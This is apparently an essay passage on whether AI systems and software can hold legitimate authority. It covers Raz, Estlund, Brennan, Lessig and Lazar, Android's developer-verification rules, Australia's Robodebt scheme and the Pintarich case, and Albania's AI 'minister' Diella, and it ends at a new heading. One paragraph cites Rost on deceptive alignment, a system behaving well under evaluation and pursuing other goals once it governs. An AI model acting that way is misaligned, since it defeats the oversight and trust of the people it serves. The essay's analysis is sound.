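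Nathan Adams proposes that an authority must also be trustworthy enough and must recognise its responsibility for changing what other people have reason to do. The Nazis would fail both conditions. Adding these conditions is a sensible repair, but neither concerns how well the authority's directives serve the subject. *The Role of Authority* makes the general point that being able to play the role of an authority is not enough to be an authority.

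In *What Is the Problem with Authority*, Owens doubts that an authority's greater wisdom removes all the sting of a command. He also argues that when someone obeys a binding command, responsibility for complying passes from the subordinate to the superior. Wolff, by contrast, thought people stay responsible for whatever they do under orders. If Owens is right, a superior must be able to bear responsibility, and good judgement does not guarantee that ability.

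### "What makes you boss?"

The political philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people probably know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them a right to do it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy, and answers the would-be ruler with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the question to superintelligent AI, which would have to show why its ability gives it authority rather than just making it useful. Rost adds that Daniel Viehoff also rejects rule by experts without doubting that experts exist.

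Estlund supports his objection with a test: nobody may have authority over others unless the justification for it is acceptable to all qualified points of view. A mistaken view can be qualified, but a crazy or vicious one cannot. A justification can therefore be true and still fail the test. Even if one church knew how people could save their souls, many reasonable people would reject its teaching, so that knowledge would not entitle the church to rule them. Estlund thinks that any list of political experts would face similar objections. He argues that democracy can pass the test because people can agree that it makes better decisions than chance would, without agreeing on who is wise.

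The result depends largely on who counts as qualified. Experts pass easily if only people who recognise their wisdom count, but if almost everyone counts, even democracy may fail, since some thoughtful people are anarchists. Estlund's position lies between these extremes, and evidence could change which views count as qualified. Nobody today thinks it reasonable to doubt that surgeons operate better than barbers. If an AI system had run power grids better than human engineers for decades, denying that it was better might not be a qualified view either. But people can accept that someone is an expert without accepting her as their boss, as patients do with their doctors.

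### Rule by the knowledgeable

Jason Brennan, another American philosopher, replies that most voters should not be anyone's boss. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He argues that if a jury finds a man guilty without paying attention to the evidence, enforcing its verdict wrongs him. An electorate also imposes its decisions by force on people who cannot easily escape them, and Brennan argues that these people too have a right to competent decisions. The systems he considers include limiting the vote to people who pass a test, giving extra votes to people who know more, and letting everyone vote but using statistics to estimate what the same public would have chosen if better informed.

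Brennan thinks that this avoids the expert/boss fallacy, because he claims only that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that knowledge gives experts a right to rule. The distinction is fair, but it does not fully answer the objection. If a test excludes half the voters, the other half will rule them, and those who failed can still ask why they should obey. Similarly, a defendant's right to a competent jury does not give the most competent person a right to appoint himself to it.

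Estlund objects that the people who passed such a test might also share biases, for example because they were richer than average, and that these biases could do more harm than their knowledge did good. Brennan's statistical proposal partly answers this objection by adjusting for differences in income, race and sex. But somebody would have to choose the questions that measure how well informed people are, and political parties would have good reason to fight over them.

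According to Rost, Hélène Landemore argues that a group of people deliberating together can outperform individual experts because its members think in different ways. The farmer and her neighbour could sometimes correct a better judge when they both disagreed with him. If the forecaster were right 99 per cent of the time and six farmers were each right 70 per cent of the time, the farmers would probably be right when all six disagreed with him. Brennan can answer that this works only if people's mistakes are largely independent, and that voters who watch the same news make many of the same mistakes. If voters are right less often than chance, adding more of them makes the result worse.

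### Applying Raz's theory to AI

In Raz's theory, a ruler's legitimacy does not depend on where the ruler came from or whether anyone voted for it, so the theory is a natural choice for people who want to justify rule by AI. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies it to government decisions, starting from the difference between theoretical and practical authority. A system that predicts which bridges are about to collapse is at most a theoretical authority. Officials should probably close those bridges, but because the bridges are dangerous, not because the system has a right to give orders.

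A system that coordinated people would have a better claim to authority. Suppose that in the weeks after a storm, software decided which districts would get electricity at which hours. If every household did better by following the schedule than by guessing when to use power, the software could satisfy the normal justification thesis. It might then have authority over electricity use in those weeks, but that would give it none over schools or marriages. Raz also thought authority requires effective power, so people would have to follow the schedule in practice.

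Raz wrote that people exercise authority by expressing an intention to impose duties on others. It is debatable whether software has such intentions. If it does not, the duty to keep to the schedule might come from the officials who adopted it, or from its usefulness, as on Wolff's sinking ship.

Raz argued that subjects must also be able to know that an authority satisfies his conditions, or they would obey the right authority only by luck. They do not need to understand how it reasons, since a track record can be enough. The farmer could check the forecaster quickly. If the forecaster were no better than the farmer, he would have only about a 3.5 per cent chance of being right at least 18 times out of 20. An adviser on whether to go to war would be harder to check, because a country makes far fewer of these decisions. An adviser who was right 70 per cent of the time would have about a 17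 per cent chance of getting five in a row right, and nobody could see what would have happened if the country had chosen differently.

Rost argues that this condition would be especially hard to satisfy if an AI system were vastly more capable than the people it governed, because they might be unable to assess its performance. That seems right for budgets and treaties, but less so for tasks whose results anyone can see, such as supplying electricity. Rost also mentions the possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during evaluation and pursues other goals afterwards. A long record of good decisions would then be weak evidence of what the system would do once it governed. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it practically impossible to find rulers with the knowledge and virtue that rule by the wise would require. A superintelligent system might have the knowledge,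 but people would still need a way to tell whether it had the virtue.

Placani doubts that people can know whether even ordinary authorities satisfy Raz's conditions. She argues that showing people they would do better by obeying an authority gives them a reason to act as if it were legitimate, but not to believe that it is. Raz can answer this objection with his account of duty, as he can answer Darwall's. Her other objections are harder to answer. People may have no way to compare the value of a better decision with the value of deciding for themselves, and "better" may be too vague for them to tell whether their decisions have improved. These problems hardly matter for water toys in a marina, but they would matter a great deal if an AI system decided how much a country should spend on its old people and how much on its children.

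The independence condition may also apply to whole societies. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI system called Landru that makes better policies than politicians and responds faster to changes in public opinion. After a politician ignores its advice with bad results, the citizens vote in a referendum to let it make every decision automatically. Slater argues that something is still missing, and compares Landru to an assistant who orders new furniture without asking. The employer could reasonably feel wronged even if she would have ordered the same furniture. If she had told the assistant to decide such things for her, he would not wrong her, but she might still feel she had too little part in the decision.

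Slater's remedy is for Landru to propose policies and for the citizens to authorise them, perhaps by voting. Landru would have to explain each policy well enough for the citizens to know what they were authorising, so they would sometimes lose good policies that were too complicated to explain. Raz's theory allows this loss where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. That is plausible for a country's constitution or its decision to go to war, but much less plausible for the timing of its traffic lights.

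## Rules that software enforces by removing the choice

A ruler usually has to tell people what to do, and they can refuse. A driver who does 60 mph under a 55 mph limit breaks the law, and the state may fine her. But if her car could not go faster than 55, she could not break the limit, and the police would have no reason to stop her for speeding. She would keep to the limit whatever she thought of it, even if she didn't know it existed. A speed limiter is a kind of force because it controls what she can do, but it works without the threats that Hart's gunman makes or the orders that a legislature gives.

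Phones already enforce rules in this way. On 30 September 2026, Google began requiring Android app developers to verify their identity, starting in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Its stated aim is to stop anonymous scammers from spreading malicious software. People can now install apps from participating stores on a certified Android device only if the developers are verified (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The rule will apply worldwide from January 2027, according to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026).

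People can still install an unregistered app through what Google calls the "advanced flow", which involves extra steps and a 24-hour wait. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a side door for power users. Phone owners who are willing to wait can therefore opt out, contrary to the Keep Android Open campaign's claim that there is "no opt-out". The choice is harder for developers, who by the campaign's account must register with Google, sign its contract, pay and hand over government ID. If they refuse, they lose every user who will not go through the extra steps.

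### Code as regulation

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in a January 2000 magazine essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, that software and hardware regulate people much as laws do. The internet's basic protocols pass on data without identifying who sent it or what it contains, which made censorship hard for governments. Lessig attributed this freedom to the code, whereas many people thought it was part of the internet's nature. He wrote that companies were already adding layers that could identify users and label content.

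The details of such a layer affect users' privacy. Lessig imagined a digital certificate that proves someone is an adult without revealing her name, and another that shows her name, address, age and citizenship every time she uses it. A website could exclude children with either, but only the first protects her privacy. Lessig argued that because people write the code, the internet would be regulated whether or not governments stepped in. The public could only decide whether to help choose the rules or leave them to the programmers.

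Android is a good example. For years people could easily install apps from unidentified developers because Google had built the system that way. Google has now added an identification layer, which no legislature had to approve.

Lessig also used the slogan "code is law", but people can choose to break a law, and software can remove that choice. Grimmelmann (2005) argued in *Regulation by Software* that software is a distinct way of regulating because it is automated, immediate and plastic. It runs without further human decisions, it prevents forbidden behaviour instead of punishing it later, and programmers can build almost any system they can describe precisely. A wall is also automated and immediate, but it is hard to move. Whoever controls software can stop people as a wall does and change the rules more easily than a legislature can.

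### What can be done and what ought to be done

Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, calls this way of regulating "technological management". One of his examples in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019) is the drone sighting that closed London's Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018. Some people demanded a larger no-fly zone around airports, while others wanted technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone there. A no-fly zone is a rule that drone owners ought to obey but can break, and the technology would remove that choice.

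Brownsword places regulatory technologies on a spectrum from soft to hard. At the soft end, a surveillance camera makes the police more likely to catch an offender, but she can still offend. At the hard end, technology limits what people can do in practice, whatever the law allows, and it acts entirely before anyone can break a rule. Android's rule falls somewhere between the two, because the advanced flow lets phone owners get round it, but many will give up before the 24-hour wait ends.

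Legislatures have sometimes left people a choice that technology could have removed. In the 1970s the US Department of Transportation favoured a device that would stop a car from starting unless its occupants wore seat belts. It estimated that the device would save 7,000 lives a year and prevent 340,000 injuries. Congress rejected it in 1974, and historians whom Brownsword quotes say that its members saw the car as a private space. Brownsword also took a 2019 EU proposal for speed limiters as an example of hard technological management, but the rule that the EU adopted lets drivers override the system.

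Brownsword calls technological management "non-normative" because it does not appeal to anyone's judgement about what to do. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, agree that a rule can guide people's conduct only if they can still break it in practice. But they object that Brownsword looks only at the people whom the technology constrains. One of his examples is a golf cart whose satellite positioning keeps it on a set path. The golfer receives no instruction that she could follow or ignore, but somebody had to decide where the path should run, and legal rules can guide that decision. They argue that code shifts the guidance from users to designers, owners and operators.

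This seems right, and it helps explain why the Android rule looks so different to different people. A developer receives a demand that she can accept or refuse, while someone who taps "install" may find that the app does not install and never learn why.

### The power of a go-between

The Australian philosopher Seth Lazar focuses on systems that stand between people, such as social networks, search engines, app stores and operating systems. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he distinguishes two ways of shaping how people deal with one another. Extrinsic power works from outside, as when a law forbids fraud but leaves buyers and sellers to deal with each other directly. Intermediary power works through the connection between people. Lazar compares extrinsic power to the banks of a river and intermediary power to the bonds that hold the water together.

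Go-betweens are much older than computers. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago destroys a marriage by controlling what a husband believes about his wife, but he can work on only a few people at a time. Language and custom shape everyone's dealings, but nobody can change them at will. Lazar thinks algorithmic systems are unusual because they combine the reach of a language with Iago's adaptability. When Mark Zuckerberg decided that Facebook should show people less divisive political material, he changed what they saw without needing their cooperation.

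Lazar argues that anyone who governs in this way must answer three separate questions: what the power is for, how they use it, and who is entitled to use it. He does not conclude that people should abolish this power, because users would not give up the benefits and somebody has to protect them from one another.

Google's rule serves a good purpose if it stops scammers from emptying people's bank accounts. Google can also defend how it introduced the rule, since it announced it a year before it took effect anywhere and began with four countries. But neither point shows that Google is entitled to decide which developers may reach the owners of Android phones. If Brazil's congress passed an identical rule and ordered Google to apply it, every phone in Brazil would work exactly as before, but elected representatives would have made the decision.

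Lazar holds that the right to govern must come from the community, through democratic procedures. Facebook set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. Lazar thinks the board often decides reasonably and follows excellent procedures, but has no authority to govern because its power comes from the company's own decision. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, reaches a similar conclusion about descriptive legitimacy. Appeals and reasoned opinions may persuade the public that a company moderates speech fairly, but they do not explain why it should have so much power over speech.

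This standard doesn't require a mandate for every design choice, such as the shape of a phone, because Lazar accepts that people may decide as they like within a domain that is properly theirs. The dispute about Android is therefore partly about whose domain it is. Google wrote the operating system, but the person who bought the phone has at least as good a claim to decide what runs on it.

Google could also say that its users have consented, or that they can leave. In *Algorithms and the justification of power*, MacInnes reports that Lazar rejects both arguments. Lazar thinks most people can no longer reasonably do without such systems, and that those who stay away still have to live with their effects on everyone else. He also denies that the existence of better companies excuses a bad one. That reply is less convincing, because a person who could easily leave and chooses to stay has at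 least some reason to accept the rules. But leaving Android would not help much, since the main alternative is the iPhone, whose owners, as Keverenge points out, have never really been free to install whatever they want.

### Rule by automation

Automated enforcement can remove an official's discretion in applying the law while leaving people able to break it. If a speed camera automatically fines everyone it catches, a driver can still speed, but no officer can decide to let her off. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) defend systems of this kind.

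Sparks and Jayaram base their argument on the republican idea of freedom developed by the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this view, someone dominates a person if he has uncontrolled power to interfere with her choices, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because everything depends on what the master wants. Sparks and Jayaram think officials can dominate people in a smaller way. For example, when the law lets the police search anyone they reasonably suspect, the standard is so vague that other authorities will often defer to the officer's opinion. Pettit would accept such discretion if people trusted the officer, could contest his decision, and had an equal say in the law behind it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that the person the officer searches is still subject to his will.

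An automated system has no will, so on Pettit's definition it cannot dominate anyone. It also applies the same rule on every occasion. A driver may feel she has to be polite to the officer who stops her, but politeness has no effect on a camera.

The obvious objection is that the system carries out its designers' will. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even a rule made by a powerful few is better than their case-by-case decisions, because people know what to expect and need not seek anyone's favour. They also argue that the public can control an automated system as it controls the law. Elected representatives would adopt it, citizens could contest its decisions, and those decisions would depend only on factors that everyone could accept. They concede that a bank's lending algorithm that met none of these conditions would merely impose the bankers' will.

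The answer about known rules works only if the rules stay the same. A legislature usually has to debate and vote in public before it changes a law, whereas a company can rewrite its software overnight and, as Lazar points out, can treat each user differently. If Google could lengthen the 24-hour wait, close the advanced flow or exempt a developer it liked, developers would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with Google. By Pettit's test, that power would matter even if Google never used it. It would also reach much further than that of a police officer with a grudge, since whoever controls the code can affect every phone at once and not just the people on one stretch of road.

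Public control is therefore the answer that matters. It can work well, because journalists and courts may find it easier to examine one automated rule than thousands of roadside decisions. A speed camera comes close to meeting the conditions if a legislature sets the limit and a court hears appeals, but Google's rule does not, at least until governments take some control over how Google may change it.

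Sparks and Jayaram also have some unease about their own proposal. A citizen can blame or resent an official who treats her badly, and the official may feel it. She can criticise an automated system, but blaming it is pointless, and its designers may say they could not have foreseen her case. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that being open to blame may be part of what makes officials and citizens equals.

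### What people lose when they cannot disobey

Lazar calls the possibility of resistance an "accidental virtue" of law. Enforcing a law against everyone costs too much, so governments have to publish their laws and rely on most people to comply willingly, which leaves room for others to refuse. He compares this to insurance, in which lucky people support unlucky ones only because nobody knows in advance who will be lucky. If insurers could predict this from genetic tests, the support would end unless somebody deliberately restored it. Software that removes the choice could end people's ability to refuse in the same way.

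The most serious loss is conscientious refusal. In the 1850s some Americans broke the Fugitive Slave Act by hiding people who had escaped from slavery. If a device had made hiding anyone impossible, they could not have saved anybody from the law, however much they hated it. An Android developer whose app helps protesters avoid arrest may have good reason not to give any company her name. The advanced flow still gives her a way to reach her users, though a day's wait could matter a great deal during a protest.

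People also break laws to challenge them in court. In 1961 the US Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives, largely because the state hardly ever enforced it. Later that year Estelle Griswold and Lee Buxton opened a birth-control clinic in New Haven, and the police soon arrested them. Their conviction gave the court a case it had to take seriously, and in 1965 it struck the law down. If a machine had prevented anyone from obtaining contraceptives, Griswold and Buxton could not have broken the law. Citizens might have sued the machine's operator instead, but only if some law let them. Suing is harder when the operator is a company, because constitutional rights in the United States mostly restrain the government.

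Disobedience can also be a sign that a rule is bad. In 1974 the United States adopted a national speed limit of 55 mph, which drivers broke in enormous numbers. Congress relaxed it in 1987 and abolished it in 1995. If no car had been able to exceed 55, legislators would have heard complaints but would not have seen how few people kept to the limit when they had a choice. This evidence is never conclusive, since people also break good laws, such as those against drunk driving. People who comply when they could get away with disobeying probably accept the rule to some degree, which is evidence of its descriptive legitimacy, but compliance is not evidence of acceptance when people have no choice.

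These objections have to be weighed against the interests of the people whom a broken rule would have harmed. In Meta's virtual world, Horizon, a "personal boundary" stops users from moving their avatars too close to someone else's. A rule against groping would have let Meta ban offenders afterwards, but the boundary prevents the groping, so nobody has to prove or punish an offence. The seat-belt device would have prevented thousands of deaths that no fine could undo. Prevention also treats people more equally in one respect, because a speed limiter restrains even rich drivers who can afford to pay speeding fines.

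The boundary takes away almost nothing of value, because it is hard to imagine a good reason of conscience for groping an avatar. A speed limiter with no override is a harder case, because the driver may be rushing a dying passenger to a hospital. An override lets her use her judgement, and it could also record how often drivers find the limit intolerable. Android's 24-hour wait might do something similar for phones, since it gives people time to think when a scammer is rushing them. But Google designed this exception to its own rule, and the people who depend on it have no obvious way to stop Google from removing it.

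### Whether a barrier can claim authority

A system that never issues commands cannot have practical authority in the ordinary sense, because it gives people no reasons to act. A speed limiter only prevents the driver from going faster than 55. If authority were only a right to be obeyed, nobody would have to justify a limiter.

Lazar challenges that conclusion by imagining a virtual world, Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their lives. Nobody there can steal, hit anyone or send a forbidden message, because the software makes it impossible. Its rulers need no laws or police, and its inhabitants have no duty to obey, since people can have such a duty only if they are able to disobey. Yet the inhabitants could still ask what gives the designers the right to decide which actions are possible. Lazar concludes that political philosophers should ask who has a right to govern, where governing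 includes both commanding people and limiting their options. In his view, the corresponding duty is not to resist or interfere with the governing power.

This resembles the duty that Morris and Edmundson defend, not to obstruct those who enforce the law. It also shows that software rarely removes every choice, because people can often tamper with it. The driver could pay a mechanic to disable the limiter, though she might well be wrong to do so if a legitimate legislature had required the limiter.

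But she would wrong her fellow citizens, or perhaps the government that acts for them, rather than the limiter. They are therefore the ones who can claim authority, and the device is only their instrument. Lazar does say that some AI systems exercise power themselves. A chatbot may have to interpret vague and conflicting principles when it refuses a request, so its makers may not have foreseen the refusal. That gives the chatbot power over what its user can do, but she does not acquire a duty to accept its judgement just because she has to look elsewhere for help.

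Lazar thinks the question of right would remain even if Pre-Emptopolis had no living designers. It would, but it seems fairly easy to answer. If nobody alive had a claim to keep the system running, the city's inhabitants would do no wrong by switching it off, just as villagers may pull down an abandoned wall that blocks their road.

The new rule does not apply to uncertified versions of Android, and the owner of an Android phone can sometimes replace Google's software with one. If Brazil's congress had made the rule and forbidden people to evade it, a Brazilian who replaced the software might wrong her fellow citizens. But Google made the rule, and unless she has promised Google to leave its software alone, it is hard to say whom she would wrong.

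## How official authority passes to software, and when it does not

Besides requiring devices such as speed limiters, governments use software to decide what particular people owe, what they will receive and what they may do. Whether anyone has to respect such a decision depends on how the software acquired the power to make it.

### From a constitution to a computer

*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) explains that under German constitutional law, every use of public power should trace back to the people by two routes. The first is through legislation. Voters elect a legislature, and officials may interfere with someone's freedom or property only if a statute explicitly lets them. The second is through appointments, because an official must owe her post to a government that owes its position to parliament. Private bodies may sometimes exercise public powers,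 but the exception needs a justification, such as the body's superior expertise.

Software fits the first route much better than the second. It can apply a statute, but it holds no office, and a parliament cannot question it or dismiss it. The usual solution is to keep an official in the chain and treat the program's output as hers. When Australia recovers an overpaid benefit, for example, the chain has six links:

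1. The constitution lets Parliament make laws about social security.
2. A statute sets out who is entitled to what, and lets the government recover overpayments.
3. The head of a department holds the power to apply the statute.
4. The department instructs its staff to build a system that does so.
5. The system compares records and produces a letter stating a debt.
6. The government collects the debt, if necessary from the person's tax refund or bank account.

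Officials can pass on only the power they received. If the statute does not let a department head do something, she cannot let a computer do it for her. But a computer's demand can take effect even when the power behind it was not validly passed on, because a bank that receives an official demand will usually hand over the money whether or not the customer owes it.

Courts have long accepted that an official named in a statute need not make every decision personally. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal held that civil servants may make decisions in a minister's name, because no minister could make them all and the minister still answers to Parliament. The judges added that a minister who gave an important matter to someone too junior to handle it would have to answer to Parliament for that too. The same reasoning could apply to a minister who gave such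 a matter to a program unable to handle it.

The software may also do only part of the work. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists systems that gather facts, guide an official through the law, recommend an answer, make an interim assessment or make the decision itself. The software formally takes the official's place only in the last case.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. The government had the means to collect the money, but it had no lawful basis for hundreds of thousands of the debts.

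The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients had to report every fortnight. The tax office held income figures for longer periods. The system divided a person's total evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared this average with what she had reported. If the average was higher, the system sent her a letter asking her to confirm or update her income. If she did not explain the difference well enough, it treated the average as her real income and sent her a debt notice.

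Suppose a woman works for 13 fortnights of the year at A$2,000 each, earning A$26,000. She is out of work for the other 13, claims benefits only then, and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. The system spreads the A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so it assigns her A$1,000 of income in each fortnight when she had none.

The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose for simplicity that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. Someone who earned A$1,000 in a fortnight would be entitled to only A$50. The system therefore calculates that the government overpaid the woman by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and generates a bill for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

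The average matches the person's income for the year as a whole but not for any single fortnight. It would be right for someone with a steady wage, and officials had sometimes lawfully used averaging before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. But many people who need benefits have casual or seasonal work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the later royal commission, points out that students were especially likely to suffer, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The department had good reason to expect these errors. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission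 report* (2023).

Recipients could correct the figure by sending in payslips or bank statements, but the letters sometimes concerned jobs from several years earlier, and many people struggled to find the records. The government could not prove the debts, but the scheme in effect put the burden of proof on recipients.

The statute let the government recover overpayments, but averaged income alone could not prove that someone had been overpaid. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging, and stated that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. The royal commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, "allowed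 Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the legal advice had apparently been reversed. Morrison has rejected the commission's findings against him.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. It still collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal that reviews officials' decisions had rejected income averaging about 29 times. The government did not take any of these rulings to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone, and it kept the scheme running for another two and a half years.

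The scheme ended after a test case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared the demand against her invalid, because the information before the decision-maker could not have shown that she owed the money. The government had already consented to the court's declarations, although the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* presents them as the court finding the scheme unlawful. In 2020 the government cancelled the averaged debts and began repaying what it had collected.

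In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of the refunds. Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known it was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

Then a royal commission published thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had never seen. It reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", and described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Two recipients tried to reopen the settlement, and the government agreed to a new one, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the additional cost at up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation.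 About 116,000 people had registered for it, and the last individually assessed claims should be paid by the end of July 2028.

The new settlement covers a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were exceeding their powers or recklessly ignored the possibility. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether officials had done so. Justice Jonathan Beach thought the claim was stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems had become apparent.

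The software worked as its designers intended. An official with a calculator could have made the same unlawful demands, but she would have made far fewer, and she might have noticed that a student had not worked during term. Automation removed a point at which somebody might have refused, much as an automated army would remove soldiers' chance to refuse.

Parliament could have fixed the legal defect by passing a law that allowed averaging. The government would then have had legal power to demand the A$5,850, even though the woman had earned nothing in those 13 fortnights. Accuracy alone would not have given the system authority either. Abiri argues that official decisions get their legitimacy from legality, reasons, public participation and review as well as from accuracy. If the department had calculated every debt correctly but no statute had let it recover them, it would have had no more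 right to the money than a private accountant who did the same sums.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations about automated decisions. The first was a consistent legal framework under which people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The second was a body to monitor and audit such systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations at least in principle, but promised only to consider a framework and an auditor. Publishing the algorithm would probably have exposed Robodebt early, since anyone who knew the fortnightly rule could have seen the error in dividing by 26.

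### A letter that was not a decision

In Robodebt, the government enforced decisions it had no power to make. In another Australian case, a computer produced a letter announcing a decision that an official had the power to make, but the court held that nobody had made it.

In November 2014 a taxpayer named Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest charges, according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision* (2018). He asked the tax office to cancel the interest and agree to a payment arrangement. According to Harwood Andrews' *Automated processes*, an officer with delegated authority entered information into a computer template. The resulting letter offered to accept a lump sum by 30 January 2015. Pintarich paid it, and the tax office later told him he still owed interest.

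In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether the letter had cancelled the interest. The majority agreed with Pintarich that, on a natural reading, the letter meant the tax office had accepted the lump sum as settling both the tax and the interest in full. But they held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had never reached a conclusion about cancelling the interest, so there was no decision and Pintarich still owed the interest. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

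Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), he accepted that decisions usually involve the two elements the majority described, but doubted that courts should insist on both now that "intelligent" systems can make complex decisions without any human mental process. He thought a letter issued with authority should not stop being a decision merely because the official had meant something else. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports a further objection, that the majority let the tax office disown the letter's cancellation of interest while treating its payment arrangement as binding.

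Kerr's view seems better where someone has already relied on the letter. A person who signs a contract without reading it is normally bound by it, because the other party can see the signature but not what the signer was thinking. Pintarich could not see what the officer was thinking either, and the tax office had chosen the template and could have checked its wording. The majority's view has some merit, because if every computer letter were binding, a fault in a template could give away public money that no authorised person had decided to give up. But a court could protect public money by letting the office correct mistakes promptly, before anyone had paid.

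The majority's test would cause more trouble if applied to systems that work without any official. People can challenge a government "decision" under Australia's Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977. If a decision requires a mental process, a fully automated refusal might not count as one, and the person refused might have nothing to challenge under that act. *Deliberation and automation* argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision".

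Legislatures can avoid the problem by specifying whose decision a computer's decision is. Australia's social security legislation lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as her own. Nobody then has to show that an official considered the case. But such a provision cannot enlarge her powers. She could not lawfully have raised a debt from an average alone, so a computer could not do it in her name.

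### Officials who always agree with the machine

Sometimes an official signs every decision, but only after a system has effectively made it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) calls deference in governing decisions "delegation by another name" and finds that human oversight increasingly exists in name only in areas such as bail, immigration, welfare and child protection. A statute may give a judge the power to grant bail, but if she always follows a risk score, the people who built the score decide in practice who goes to jail, though no statute gave them that power.

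The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision under European data protection law if the lender drew strongly on it. The court looked at what determined the outcome, which is a much better way to find out who is exercising power than looking for a decision in an official's mind, as the Australian majority had done.

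But an official can defer to a machine without abdicating, just as the farmer did when he trusted the forecaster. She might check a system's record and decide to accept its figures on rainfall or property prices. She has not abdicated if she could still reach a different conclusion in a particular case and would have to explain the one she reached. An official with 300 files to approve in a day cannot do either, even if the law allows it.

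Deferring also matters more when the question is partly about values. Engel gave four language models three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. When this meant pulling a lever to divert a trolley, all four were more willing than human participants to intervene. When it meant pushing a person off a bridge, or sacrificing one patient for five, Anthropic's Claude was very hesitant and the other three mostly chose to sacrifice the one. If an official handed such a judgement to a model, the policy would therefore depend on which company supplied the model, and no legislature would have chosen it.

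*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* argues that algorithms cannot meet the conditions of legitimacy for some decisions, even when humans design the rules they work within. These include decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power or irreversible consequences. This seems right for removing a child from her parents, where nobody can write down in advance everything that ought to count. But it seems too broad for coercion in general, because a speed camera fine is also coercive, and having an officer sign each one would add little.

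### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that his new cabinet would include Diella, an AI system that would take charge of public procurement and free it from corruption. Diella had begun earlier that year as a virtual assistant on the government's online services site, where it helped people obtain documents. It appeared on screen as a woman in traditional Albanian dress.

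The presidential decree gave Rama himself responsibility for creating Diella and putting it into operation. It did not give the software a minister's powers. The power stopped at the third link of the chain, with a human office-holder. A recommendation from Diella to award a company a contract would have legal effect only if an official or public body with power over the contract adopted it.

The opposition Democratic Party called the arrangement unconstitutional and said it would go to the Constitutional Court. Under Albania's constitution, only someone eligible to sit in parliament can be a minister, so a minister must be an adult citizen. In a video that the government played in parliament, Diella's avatar replied that the constitution refers to institutions that serve the people, not to flesh and blood. That was a poor answer, given the eligibility rule. The government's better defence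 was that Diella was not legally a minister, but this concedes that the announcement was misleading. The decree had given the software no powers, so it would have lost none even if the opposition had won.

Diella could still gain real influence if the officials who award contracts always did what it recommended. Power would then lie largely with whoever trained, configured and maintained the system. A bidder who would have bribed a procurement official might instead try to bribe a programmer. Calling the software a minister would make this shift in power harder to notice, because ministers can be questioned, dismissed and prosecuted, and Albanians might reasonably assume that Diella could be too.

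### Permission to prescribe

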